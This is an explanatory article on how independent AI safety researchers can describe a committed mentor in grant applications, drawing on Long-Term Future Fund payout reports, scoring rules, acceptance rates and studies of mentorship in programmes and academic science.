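# Naming a committed mentor in grant applications for independent AI safety research

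## Independent research grants and what counts as a committed mentor

Independent AI safety researchers study how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence without being employed to do so by a university, company or institute. A grant replaces the salary, usually with a stipend for a few months to a year, and may also cover computing, travel or tuition. Many applicants are students, recent graduates or people leaving another career, with little earlier work for a funder to inspect. Some can name a committed mentor, an experienced researcher who has agreed to give regular time to the project.

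Much of the public reasoning about independent research grants comes from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants, many to individuals, to reduce global catastrophic risks, especially from AI. The fund was part of EA Funds, a grantmaking body at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Between 2017 and its closure in 2026, it made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds (2026), an average of roughly $42,000 each.

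The grants varied widely in size. The fund publishes payout reports, which list its grants and sometimes give reasons for them. *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues) lists $4,800 for a three-month project on how quickly AI might advance, $14,125 for three months to build a tool for inspecting neural networks, and $45,000 for a nine-month apprenticeship to an established researcher. Logan Smith, whose team found interpretable directions inside language models, received $40,000 every six months for two years, according to a later payout report (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024).

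These researchers are called "independent" because of how they earn a living, and they can still have help. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth (2021) distinguishes self-employment from a stronger independence in which the researcher also chooses the agenda. By this distinction, someone who works under a mentor can be self-employed but have much less freedom to choose the agenda.

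### Where applications go in late 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) no longer accepts applications or donations, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*. Its managers announced the decision in August 2026 in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. They thought other work was more valuable for them to do, and other grantmakers had set up large programmes for technical research and career transitions. Grants to individuals were also among those that caused legal complications for CEA. About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and other projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor.

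That successor is the Transformative AI Fund, which Lowe Lundin heads with a new full-time team. It is always open, it funds individuals as well as organisations, and its grants typically run from $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. A newcomer who wants a research stipend can apply, but EA Funds' case for the new fund emphasised a shortage of organisations and founders, and listed upskilling grants among the things the field already had. The charity adviser Giving What We Can, in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, decided it could not apply its evaluation of the LTFF to a fund with a new team and an altered scope. For the same reason, what LTFF managers wrote about mentors may not reflect how Lundin's team will judge applications.

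Oliver Habryka, one of the old managers, started Lightcone Commons, a platform on which evaluators recommend grants to several funders at once. Individuals can apply, and rounds are expected about every three months. Evaluators rank projects and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow, so applications aren't judged by a single average score. Other old managers work part-time for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which has a similar procedure to the LTFF's. People with open LTFF applications don't need to reapply. The managers are still considering those applications and have passed most of them to Lightcone Commons with the applicants' permission.

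None of the published criteria require a mentor. The ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* lists factors including a clear account of how the work reduces risk, a track record, and the value of what the funder might learn from the grant, but it does not mention mentors. An EA Funds application page from about 2021 covered eligibility and grant sizes and did not mention mentors either. An early Long-Term Future Fund form, quoted in the fund's *Long Term Future Fund application is closing this Friday*, invited people to spend a few months on an open problem in AI alignment and write up their ideas. It makes sense to describe a mentor in the project plan, even if the form has no box for one.

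### How the LTFF scored an application

Managers Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh described the procedure in the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (August 2023). One manager, the principal investigator, took charge of each application, weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add their own scores. The fund approved an application if its average score exceeded the funding bar, then 2.9.

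A hypothetical application with scores of 3, 3 and 2 averages 2.67 and fails. If the third manager gives it a 3, the average rises to 3.0 and it passes. One extra point from one manager raises the average by a third of a point when three managers score, or half a point when two do. A modest change of mind could therefore decide a close case, but an application averaging 1 would need far more.

Averaging also allows one enthusiastic manager to get a grant approved. Scores of 5, 2 and 2 average 3.0 and pass, although two of the three managers would have preferred to spend the money elsewhere. This is consistent with the fund's general policy, which Zhang and colleagues describe as leaning towards a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral.

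The score needed for funding changed with the money available. It was 2.0 before November 2022 and 2.5 from then until July 2023, so the hypothetical application that fails with a score of 2.9 would have passed a few weeks earlier. In a more relevant example from Zhang, the mentee of a fairly prominent researcher asks for a stipend of six to twelve months to pursue a project that excites the mentor but not the fund managers. Zhang grouped this applicant with other promising but unexceptional young people, and guessed that the median application of this kind would score just above the old bar of 2.0 and a bit below 2.5. The mentor in this example has no vote, so their opinion matters only to the extent that it changes the managers' scores.

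Managers scored carefully only near the bar and were mostly estimating whether a grant would clear it, so a point on the scale does not represent a fixed amount of good. Clearing the bar also did not guarantee prompt payment. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund temporarily put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had cleared it, because its managers were unsure how much money was coming.

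### Acceptance rates

Some of the fund's published acceptance rates count every application, while others leave out desk rejections, the applications that managers turn down without a full evaluation. The 2020 figures come from *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) by Asya Bergal, the fund's former chair. The later figures come from the payout reports and Zhang and Parikh's account of the funding bar.

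| Period | Funded | Share of all applications | Share excluding desk rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 of 211 | 16% | not given |
| July to December 2021 | 34 grantees | not given | 54% |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 263 of 878 | 30% | not given |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 159 of 825 | 19.3% | 23.7% (159 of 672) |

Comparing the 54% acceptance rate of late 2021 with the 30% of the following period exaggerates the fall, because only the 30% figure includes hopeless applications. The like-for-like comparison is 54% with 23.7%, which is still a steep drop. A higher bar explains part of the drop, but the applicant pool also matters. In 2020, before the bar began to rise, the fund accepted a smaller share of all applications than it did in 2023–24.

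These rates also cover everything the LTFF paid for, including workshops, degrees and biosecurity projects, so none of them gives a newcomer's chance of getting a research stipend. They are also out of date. The LTFF returned to fixed grant rounds in early 2025, partly to reset its standard for funding, and neither its closing notice nor the announcement of the new Transformative AI Fund gives an acceptance rate for 2025 or 2026. EA Funds has promised the new fund's first quarterly report before the end of 2026.

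### What makes a mentor committed

A committed mentor is a named, experienced researcher who has agreed to give regular time to the applicant's project. This excludes an unnamed "someone at a leading lab", a researcher who has only sent a friendly reply to an email, and one who has only promised to be around if needed. The nine-month apprenticeship from 2021 is a clear case. The grant paid for the apprenticeship itself, in which Aysajan Eziz was to work with John Wentworth, whose research the fund had already supported.

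Unlike a mentor, a reference only tells a funder what the applicant is like and how good their earlier work was. Bergal and colleagues describe a biology student whose former colleague, a biosecurity researcher, gave a positive reference, but they don't mention that researcher guiding the degree. References still matter a great deal. Wentworth, summarising Habryka's view, names three ways to win an LTFF grant for alignment research: a reference from someone the managers know and trust, an application that shows a real understanding of the problem, and public writing that shows the same. A mentor can also act as a reference, and often will, but the application should make both roles plain.

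A collaborator shares the work. Benedikt Hoeltgen's ten-month grant in 2021 paid for research with Sören Mindermann and Jan Brauner in a group at Oxford, and Anson Ho's paid for a project with Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. Senior collaborators may well teach, but "working with" doesn't show whether anyone has agreed to read the junior person's drafts or tell them if the project is failing. If someone has, the application should say so.

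PhD supervisors have duties from the university that continue whether or not the grant arrives. A supervisor counts as a committed mentor if the project falls within what they have agreed to supervise and they know enough about it to help. Enrolment alone does not establish either condition. When the LTFF paid for part of Gabriel Mukobi's master's degree at Stanford, Zhang and colleagues noted that Mukobi might get less mentorship relevant to alignment than grantees continuing from MATS, a programme that matches new researchers with mentors.

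Admiration is the weakest of these relations. A well-known researcher may call an idea promising and never think about it again. Funders also collect such opinions themselves. For one anonymous biosecurity grant, Zhang asked an academic and a second researcher outside academia, and both liked the approach and thought the applicant was suited to it. Their views helped the applicant, but they were advising the fund and had not taken on any of the work.

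A mentor who calls once a month only just meets the definition. The calls are regular, but a six-month grant would include six of them, compared with about 26 weekly meetings, and a researcher could spend four weeks on a mistake before anyone noticed. The commitment is stronger if the mentor also reads drafts between calls.

A co-author also qualifies as a mentor if their guidance goes beyond their own share of the paper. But a senior co-author has a reason to praise the project in their endorsement, because the grant pays for someone to work on their paper. A separate reference from someone with no stake in the project would help.

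A mentor who has agreed on the condition that the grant comes through counts as committed, as long as the grant is the only thing still undecided. The condition is reasonable because the applicant may have no time to do the work without the money. "I will meet you weekly if you are funded" is therefore a commitment, but "Let's talk again if you are funded" is not, because the mentor has yet to agree to anything beyond another conversation.

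### Making the commitment checkable

A manager who reads that a respected researcher "is supporting" a project cannot tell which of these relations the applicant means. The applicant can remove most of the doubt by stating the mentor's name, the hours the mentor has agreed to give, the project they have agreed to guide, how to contact them, and what happens if they leave.

Funders' guidance supports giving a mentor's name and contact details, though it is about references rather than mentors specifically. Tom Barnes, a grantmaker, lists giving no references as a common mistake in applications, because grantmakers often contact references and find claims hard to verify without them. Barnes also warns against filling space with irrelevant information. References are optional in CEA's *Funding Approved Organizer*, a form for people who run local effective altruism groups. Applicants can name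 people they still need to ask, if they say so clearly, and staff may contact a reference they already know without telling the applicant first. A mentor should therefore see the application before it is submitted, or at least know how they are described in it.

The case for including the mentor's hours, the agreed project and a plan for the mentor's departure is inferred from what a manager has to judge. Stated hours show that the mentor has committed time to guiding the applicant, beyond general support. Describing the project shows that the mentor has agreed to this work rather than an earlier version. The departure plan matters most when the project depends on the mentor's data, code or specialist knowledge, since the stipend might otherwise keep paying for work that the applicant cannot finish alone.

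An applicant can say all of this in a few plain sentences. Habryka told Wentworth that applicants should write as if emailing him about their plans. Here is an invented example: "Dr Rao has agreed to meet me for an hour each week from March to August and to comment on two drafts. She has read this proposal, agrees with the plan, and is happy for you to write to her at the address below. Her offer depends only on my getting the grant. If she has to stop, I will finish the first experiment, which I can do alone, and ask you before starting the second."

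## How a mentor is expected to improve the research

The argument for funding mentored projects rests on four premises: research suffers when people work alone, a mentor supplies what they are missing, they could not easily do without it, and the improvement matters to the funder. Adam Gleave, then an LTFF manager, gave a short version of this argument when explaining why the fund gave Adam Shimi $60,000 for a year of independent research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

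In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) payout report, Gleave reported applying "a fairly high bar" to long-term independent research because it is hard to be productive in isolation. Gleave was more positive about Shimi for several reasons. Shimi had a recent PhD in computer science, and so was more likely to progress with limited oversight. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was informally mentoring Shimi for about an hour a week. Shimi also wanted to join an organisation eventually, but the pandemic had made it hard to find a position.

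Gleave thought the mentor would provide accountability and an independent perspective. He also thought that Shimi's PhD made supervision less necessary and that the isolation would probably be temporary, because Shimi was looking for a job. Gleave had also liked Shimi's review of earlier research on goal-directedness. The grant therefore doesn't show whether Gleave would have funded someone with the same weekly hour of mentoring but no research training. Hubinger was a guest manager of the fund at the time but took no part in the vote or the final discussion.

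Some people do excellent research alone. In the same round, four of the fund's six managers gave the maximum score to John Wentworth's application for independent research. But Wentworth had already published a large body of work that other researchers admired, so his case is weak evidence about beginners.

An hour a week also comes to about 50 hours a year, less than 3% of a full-time researcher's working time. In that time a mentor can ask what has happened since the last call and whether the plan still makes sense, but can't check every experiment. A newcomer may well need more help than Shimi did. SPAR, a part-time remote programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, lets its mentors commit 2 to 10 hours a week.

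### Three dangers of working alone

Daniel Eth, another guest manager, considered the problems of isolation in more detail when the fund gave Tegan McCaslin $80,401 for research on AI forecasting and strategy. It was McCaslin's third LTFF grant for independent research. Eth supported it mainly because of what the first two had produced, including a report comparing bird and primate brains, but was unsure that working independently was McCaslin's best option.

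Eth worried most that independent researchers can lose touch with the concerns of their field and produce work of negligible value. A mentor can help prevent this by questioning the project before the researcher has spent months on it. Feedback on a shared draft comes later, and if nobody responds, the author can't tell whether the question was unimportant or the readers were busy. But a beginner may adopt a single mentor's mistaken view of what matters. Eth thought good judgement and knowledge of the field had kept McCaslin from losing touch, so a mentor isn't the only protection.

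Independent researchers can also get too little feedback on their projects and skills. Eth's remedy was to share unfinished work. McCaslin had already shown some to senior researchers, and Eth suggested posting more of it publicly, for example on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Posting is free and can attract readers who know things a mentor doesn't, but those readers have no obligation to reply and usually see one draft at a time. A mentor who follows the work for months can notice when the same mistake recurs.

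Good independent work may also go unread because its author has no organisation to circulate it. Eth thought this had happened to McCaslin and again recommended posting more. A well-connected mentor can send a paper to the right people, but weekly criticism does not bring readers, so sharing drafts is the more direct remedy.

Sharing work doesn't guarantee feedback. When Oliver Habryka evaluated AI Safety Camp, a programme in which selected applicants try out safety research, he found that everyone at the second camp had produced a write-up, code or something similar, but no alignment researcher seemed to have commented on any of it. He thought the format might be partly responsible, since a code repository takes a long time to read.

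Habryka's biggest concern was that the camp offered too little feedback and mentorship, which could explain some of the problems with the attendees' work. Before recommending another $85,000 in 2021, Habryka surveyed some past participants and talked to alumni who had since done promising work. The mentoring did not seem to have improved much, but some alumni reported very large benefits, and everyone Habryka reached thought the camp had been at worst slightly less valuable than what they would otherwise have done. People can evidently benefit from a programme with weak mentoring, although successful alumni may make it seem better than it was.

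### What a first project is for

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who mentors newcomers, has advised grant applicants not to expect too much from a first project. Nanda thinks independent research by someone without a track record is fairly unlikely to be impactful. Most of the benefit is that the person builds skills, finds out whether research suits them, and is better placed to get a job or do better projects later. The research question still matters, because people learn most when they sincerely try to do good research.

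If Nanda is right, a mentor is valuable mainly for what the applicant learns. Even if a mentor doubled the chance that a beginner's project produces an important result, from 4% to 8% (invented numbers), the project would still probably fail. But the mentor can help the researcher work out why, which may improve every later project. They can also give an informed opinion on whether the person should continue in research, which is hard to judge alone after one disappointment. It would make sense for applicants to say what they expect to learn from their mentor as well as what they hope to discover.

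Hubinger reasoned similarly about a $33,000 grant to an anonymous researcher. The project was only moderately exciting, but the applicant would be working closely with people at an established AI safety organisation. Hubinger thought this would substantially improve the applicant's chances of becoming a high-quality researcher.

When recommending a grant to David Krueger's new research group at Cambridge, Gleave guessed that students from a lab focused on safety might save six months to a year that they would otherwise spend reading and clarifying their ideas after graduation. That guess was about the effect of a whole PhD, and a weekly call would presumably save much less.

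Other strengths can outweigh weaker alignment mentorship, as they did when the LTFF gave Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 for a master's degree. Zhang and colleagues explain that the managers thought Mukobi was more self-motivated than the median MATS graduate and better at finding strategic directions independently. They also valued the credential and the social support a university provides. Mukobi later produced several publications, won places on four of six PhD programmes and graduated early. The decision looks good in hindsight, but nobody can tell how much more Mukobi would have achieved with a closer mentor.

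Asya Bergal, then the LTFF's chair, knew of cases where mentorship had made a big difference to employees and to independent applicants. Bergal mentioned them in an online discussion, in reply to a commenter who argued that people who apply for independent projects want to carry out their own vision, so they should need less direction than a typical new employee of an effective altruist organisation. Bergal answered that organisations also select many of their employees for being self-directed. Bergal had no strong view on whether mentoring people the LTFF had rejected was the best use of mentors' time.

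Both were relying on impressions. Someone who needs no direction may still need criticism, because they can be confident in a project that isn't good. The accountability and outside view that Gleave hoped Shimi would get from Hubinger are useful to self-directed people too.

### Evidence from mentorship programmes

Mentorship programmes have published little evidence that could show whether a mentor improves the research. Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 of them in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them relied on participants' own estimates.

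In a 2024 MATS alumni survey, 10% said the programme had brought forward their publication by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. Only 8% said it had made the publication's quality "much higher". Responding to Thomas-Walters, Ryan Kidd of MATS added that 78% of respondents thought their publication would possibly or probably not have happened without the programme.

Selection could explain much of this. MATS picks the strongest applicants, and *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* reports that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Such motivated people might have gone into research anyway. Fewer than half of the alumni answered the survey, and satisfied alumni may have been more likely to reply.

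The mentor's effect is also hard to separate from that of the rest of the programme, since MATS provides computing, support staff and the company of other fellows. In a 2025 survey asking 123 alumni how MATS had helped them, the most common answer was increased research or technical skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from the mentor (21). The last three could all help someone's career without improving their research.

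Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should have similar ability, so any later difference in their careers would mostly be due to the programme. Data from MATS (2026) suggest that selection is imprecise, since information from applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Most programmes would have to pool their data because their cohorts are small. Commenters also proposed admitting strong applicants at random, but Kidd objected that accepting even slightly weaker fellows could be a significant loss if artificial general intelligence is only a few years away.

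The same uncertainty affects the one outside assessment that Thomas-Walters found. AI Safety Camp's organisers commissioned it from Arb Research, a consultancy that had two camp alumni among its directors. AI Safety Camp reported a preliminary estimate of one new researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 spent. However, Arb Research warns in its *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* that participants were already interested in the field and might have entered it without the camp. If some would have, the true cost per additional researcher is higher.

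### Evidence from academic science

Larger studies exist outside AI safety. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, used records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They matched mentors who would later win a scientific prize with mentors who would not but had similar careers on 11 measures, such as citations and number of students. The table shows how many times as likely the future prizewinners' students were to succeed as the other mentors' students.

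| Student's later success | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Joined the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Did both and ranked in the top quarter for citations | 5.4 | 1.5 |

Everyone in the study had a mentor, so these figures compare better mentors with ordinary ones and don't show the effect of having a mentor rather than none. Some selection bias may also remain. The two groups of students got first jobs at similarly ranked universities, which suggests that they were equally able, but the most perceptive students may have spotted an exceptional mentor before the prize committees did. But the adjusted figures could also be too low, because the adjustment removes differences in the students' own citations, which good mentoring might have helped to produce.

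The advantage took a long time to appear. For about ten years after graduating, the future prizewinners' students had weaker records, averaging 28 citations a year compared with 37 for the other group. A funder who judged a mentor by the results of a six-month grant could easily miss such a benefit. Students also did better when their mentor had fewer students, which is consistent with the idea that a mentor's time matters.

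Ma and colleagues suspect that the best mentors pass on skills that are hard to write down, such as how to choose a problem or frame a question. Brian Uzzi thinks people teach these skills best face to face and worries about the effects of remote work, according to Kellogg Insight, a publication of his business school. Mentoring by video call may therefore teach them less well, although the study did not test this.

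Students were also more successful if they worked on different topics from their mentor and coauthored only a small share of their papers with them. This seems to conflict with Gleave's advice to PhD students that it is often useful to start by imitating the people nearby, because they can give the most detailed feedback. Both could be right if beginners stay close to their mentor's work at first and move away later. Gleave acknowledged that moving away is not always easy, and gave one LTFF-funded student about a 25% chance of failing to switch to more relevant research within three years.

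Mentors may matter even after a PhD. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) found that postdoctoral mentors contributed more than graduate mentors to the success of 18,856 biomedical researchers. This supports the idea that someone as well trained as Shimi can still benefit from a mentor, but the finding may partly reflect the most promising researchers having found the best postdoctoral mentors.

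*Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by reporting a randomised trial of CeMENT, a two-day workshop. There were more suitable applicants than places, so places were assigned at random. Groups of four or five participants met with one or two senior economists and spent about an hour discussing each person's work. The workshop led to about 1.6 more publications before tenure, compared with an average of 7.3 across the sample. It also raised the chance of tenure at a top-50 institution, which only 12.6% of the whole sample achieved, by 9.3 percentage points. The trial found no clear effect on the chance of getting tenure at an institution of any rank.

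Some of the benefit may have come from meeting other economists. *Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?* (Ginther and Na, 2021) found that participants gained three more coauthors before tenure. But publications still rose after the study accounted for the extra coauthors, so the advice probably helped too. All the participants already had research training and most had academic jobs, so they are more like Shimi than a recent graduate attempting a first project.

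## What a mentor's backing tells a funder, and how far it changes the decision

A mentor can help an application before doing any mentoring. Fund managers often know little about a newcomer and may not know the subject well enough to judge the plan. An expert who has talked to the applicant, read the proposal and agreed to spend an hour a week on the project has probably formed an opinion of both the applicant and the plan. The expert could have spent that hour on their own research or on another student, so their agreement is better evidence than a kind sentence in an email.

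### How much an expert's agreement can reveal

Suppose there are 100 applicants, and 20 of their projects would succeed and 80 would fail, with or without a mentor. The fund manager can't tell which 20 would succeed. Experts agree to mentor 40% of those 20 applicants, which is 8 people, and 10% of the other 80, which is also 8 people. Half of the 16 mentored projects would therefore succeed. Learning that an applicant has a mentor raises the manager's estimate of the project's chance of success from 20% to 50%, even though mentoring makes no difference in this example.

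Now suppose the experts agree to mentor almost everyone, taking 90% of the 20 who would succeed and 80% of the 80 who would not. Then 18 of the 82 mentored applicants would succeed, or 22%. That is close to the 20% rate among all applicants, so the manager learns almost nothing from a mentor's backing.

How informative a mentor's agreement is depends on how much more likely experts are to accept a good project than a bad one. In the first case they were four times as likely, and in the second only slightly more likely. Turning most people away isn't enough, because if experts had time for only 5% of applicants and picked them at random, the estimate would stay at 20%. A manager could get a rough idea of how well a mentor tells good projects from bad by asking how many people they had recently turned down, and why.

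The same backing also helps some applicants more than others. If the manager put an applicant's chance at 80%, the mentor from the first case would raise it to 94%. A chance of 2% would rise to between 7% and 8%, which is still poor. The gain is largest for applicants in between. The gain also depends on the mentor knowing something that the manager doesn't. If the same blog post impressed them both, a manager who adds the mentor's opinion to their own is counting the post twice.

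A mentor who needs an assistant for their own research agenda has a stake in the grant, much like a senior co-author. They still have reason to turn down someone incompetent, but their agreement to mentor is weaker evidence that the agenda deserves the money.

### Grants that relied on trust in someone else

The Long-Term Future Fund's clearest example is the $45,000 it gave Aysajan Eziz for an apprenticeship to John Wentworth. In the December 2021 report by Bergal and colleagues, Oliver Habryka wrote that he had little information on Eziz but was excited about more people working with Wentworth, and that this "seemed like a good bet". Habryka relied on the quality of Wentworth's research and did not mention Wentworth's opinion of Eziz. Wentworth presumably saw some promise in Eziz before agreeing to the apprenticeship, but a good researcher isn't necessarily a good judge of beginners.

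In the same round, the fund gave $305,000 to the PIBBSS Fellowship, a summer programme that matches people from other disciplines with AI safety mentors. Evan Hubinger wrote that the main reason was the strong set of mentors who were excited to take part. The fund worried that the fellows might not stay in AI safety, but it made the grant anyway, partly to find out whether they would.

Hubinger explained this kind of trust most fully when the fund gave David Reber $3,273. Reber wanted to work with Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, on a working demonstration of a cautious AI agent Cohen had helped design. Hubinger had mixed feelings about the project because he suspected the agent's theoretical guarantees would fail in modern machine learning systems. But he thought researchers with a strong record should have "a sort of tenure", meaning the fund would support their work even when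 its managers did not find the idea compelling. Cohen had such a record and seemed excited about working with Reber, so Hubinger extended this to Reber.

Hubinger gave two other reasons for the grant in the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report. The project would teach Reber a lot and might lead to theoretical work that Hubinger found more promising. The request was also small, so the standard for funding it was slightly lower. The grant shows that a trusted colleague can outweigh a manager's doubts about a project when the request is small. Cohen was arguably more of a senior collaborator than a mentor, since the two were going to work on his research together.

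Bergal, Habryka and colleagues report in *July 2021* that Reber had stopped working with Cohen, who wanted to continue the same project with James Bernardi. The fund gave Bernardi $28,320 for eight months, more than eight times Reber's grant. Hubinger noted Bernardi's solid background in machine learning engineering. But he said his thinking was mostly unchanged since Reber's grant and that he generally preferred to let Cohen choose his own collaborators, so his trust in Cohen carried over to Bernardi.

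Hubinger did not say why Reber and Cohen parted. Their case shows that such arrangements can end within months, though one case can't show how often they fail. A funder shouldn't assume that a mentor named in an application for a year's stipend will stay involved for the whole year. Here the senior person stayed, so the project could continue with someone else, but a newcomer whose mentor leaves may be in a worse position.

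Despite the split, the fund gave Reber a further grant of $20,000 later in 2021 to free up time during his PhD at Columbia, partly so that he could find mentors. But it declined to pay for a full release from teaching because Hubinger was unsure about Reber's own work.

The anonymous researcher who received $33,000 in the May 2021 round had already done some work at the AI safety organisation whose staff would collaborate on the project. Those staff had seen the applicant's work first-hand, so their willingness to continue was probably better evidence than a new mentor's first impression. Because the grant was anonymous, the fund also asked Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI to look at it, and he thought it looked "pretty solid".

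An exciting proposal can do much of what a mentor's backing does to persuade a funder. None of the managers knew much about Marc-Everin Carauleanu, who had little record in AI safety and asked for $2,491 to study how altruism evolved in humans. Hubinger's first reason for funding him was that the project was very exciting and showed good research taste. His second was his impressions of Carauleanu and a collaborator, Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea.

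When an application is strong in every respect, nobody can tell how much the adviser added. Of the July 2021 grants, Hubinger was probably most excited about the $150,000 for Nick Hay, whose advisers were Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. Hubinger praised the advisers, but Hay also had a PhD in machine learning and a project that Hubinger found novel.

### When the managers don't share the mentor's excitement

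By August 2023 the fund was less able to defer to mentors because a shortage of money had forced its managers to raise the funding bar. Two years earlier, Hubinger had written that AI safety was not very short of money. Linch Zhang's example of a borderline applicant, a mentee whose project excites only the mentor, dates from the 2023 shortage. The mentor's backing was not enough for such applicants, and Zhang said that more signs of dedication, a better track record or evidence of exceptional talent would improve his impression of them.

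Zhang and Caleb Parikh also combined real applications to make fictional ones, and sorted these by how much the fund would need to raise in six months to pay for them. The fund would need to raise the least for the most promising applications. The table shows four examples from the Long-Term Future Fund's account.

| Fictional applicant | Support described | Grant | Six-month total needed |
|---|---|---|---|
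| Highly recommended PhD graduate in theoretical computer science | None | $55,000 | $100,000 |
| Researcher with a machine learning PhD | None | $120,000 | $1 million |
| Gifted recent master's graduate in machine learning | Collaboration with a senior researcher | $75,000 | $5 million |
| Junior software engineer | Place at a notable research institution | $40,000 | $10 million |

Both people with PhDs rank above both people with support. The bar of 2.9 fell between the $1 million and $5 million groups, so the master's graduate could easily have missed out on funding that August despite the senior collaborator. The ranking suggests that research training and strong recommendations could matter more than a mentor's backing, which fits Adam Gleave's reasons for funding Adam Shimi. But it doesn't isolate the value of a mentor, because the four examples also differ in topic and cost, and Zhang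 and Parikh gave few details about each person.

In November 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published nine more fictionalised cases that it had narrowly accepted or rejected. Only one mentions mentors. The applicant wanted $40,000 for an eight-month study of how companies, regulators and others form alliances over AI governance, and respected AI policy researchers would mentor the work in an academic setting. The applicant had also recorded more than 50 interviews about emerging technology, led technical research teams and helped student groups grow from 20 to over 200 members. The application was still borderline, and the fund did not say which of the nine it had accepted, so readers can't tell whether the mentors changed the decision.

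In 2024, Parikh, who had chaired the fund, listed what he appreciated in applications. He suggested that people apply to several funders, give a concrete plan, describe any tests of it they have already done, explain why a grant is better than a job or a programme, and show how the work would eventually reduce risk. He added that none of this was essential. He did not mention mentors, but these were only the points that came to mind, so the omission doesn't mean he thought mentors unimportant. Still, an applicant with a good mentor and a vague plan would probably do better to work on the plan.

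### How often successful applicants named a mentor

The payout report by Zhang and colleagues has a table that briefly describes each grant from May 2023 to March 2024. Counting the mentored grants in that table gives a rough idea of how often successful applicants mentioned a mentor. The count covers grants to individuals for research on AI safety or governance, including research degrees, but not grants only for study, computing or travel. A grant counts as mentored if its description names a person who will mentor, supervise or advise the researcher.

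By this rule, 71 grants qualify and 5 of them name a mentor. Bilal Chughtai received two of the five, one of $48,084 for work supervised by Neel Nanda and one of $42,460 for work mentored by David Bau. Nathaniel Monson received $70,000 to move into alignment research with advice from a Professor Goldstein, who directed a machine learning centre at the University of Maryland. Cole Wyeth received $50,000 towards a PhD supervised by a Professor Hutter. An anonymous researcher received $7,400 to work part-time under Nanda.

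The other 66 descriptions do not name a mentor, though the researchers may have had one. Fifteen of these descriptions mention the MATS mentorship programme. Including them brings the total to 20 of 71, or 28%, although some of those researchers had already finished the programme. A few other cases are unclear. For example, Zachary Furman was joining Daniel Murfet's research group, but the description does not say that Murfet would supervise him.

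Applicants also wrote most of the descriptions themselves, in only a sentence or two. The equivalent line for Shimi's 2021 grant leaves out Hubinger's weekly mentoring, which appears only in Gleave's longer explanation. The true number of mentored grants in 2023–24 is therefore probably higher than 5, and may be higher than 20.

The count shows that the fund often paid for research whose description named no mentor. We can't tell from it whether naming one helped, because the fund did not publish the applications it rejected. Suppose 355 people had applied for these 71 grants. If 10 of them had named a mentor, the 5 who got grants would represent an acceptance rate of 50%, compared with 19% for everyone else. If 50 had named one, the rate would be 10%, compared with 22% for everyone else.

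Experts prefer to mentor strong applicants, who would win more grants anyway, so even a full list of rejections wouldn't show how far a mentor's backing changes the decision. A fairer test would be to have managers score each application with the mentor's name removed, then again with it restored.

### What other funders ask for

Other funders' published rules also allow for applicants without mentors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety work and until recently ran grants for people starting or changing careers. Its *Career development and transition funding* asked for a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a budget, a CV, any academic transcripts and answers to a few other questions. It did not list a mentor or a letter of reference among the required materials. One of its examples of a suitable applicant was a recent physics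 PhD who would spend six months on a self-guided machine learning curriculum and interpretability projects.

Coefficient Giving handed this programme to the training organisation BlueDot Impact in September 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* range from $20,000 to $200,000 and pay for full-time work. Applicants prepare evidence of what they have done recently, samples of their work, milestones, a budget and an explanation of how the work could reduce catastrophic risk. In the application preview, BlueDot does not ask for a mentor, though it may contact a reference or consult an expert if that could affect its decision.

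BlueDot also provides some of what a mentor would. Grantees send weekly updates and regularly talk with a staff member about whether to continue, change or narrow their plans. This should keep them accountable, but the staff member may not know the research area well enough to find a flaw in an experiment. BlueDot sometimes introduces grantees to people who can give expert feedback, so an applicant without a mentor could reasonably ask for an introduction.

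The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on how AI systems and people with different goals can cooperate. Its *Research Grants 2025* (2025) said that research training and an institutional affiliation could strengthen a proposal but were not required. The foundation offered early-career researchers up to £100,000 for projects carried out mainly by one person, and it considered how much the grant would advance their careers. Junior independent researchers could qualify, and the guidelines did not mention mentors.

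That call has closed, as has a joint call on multi-agent safety that the Cooperative AI Foundation ran with Google DeepMind and others in 2026. The foundation's 2026 PhD fellowship required applicants to be enrolled in a PhD programme or expecting to enrol. Most of them would therefore have a supervisor, but their university would have arranged the supervision.

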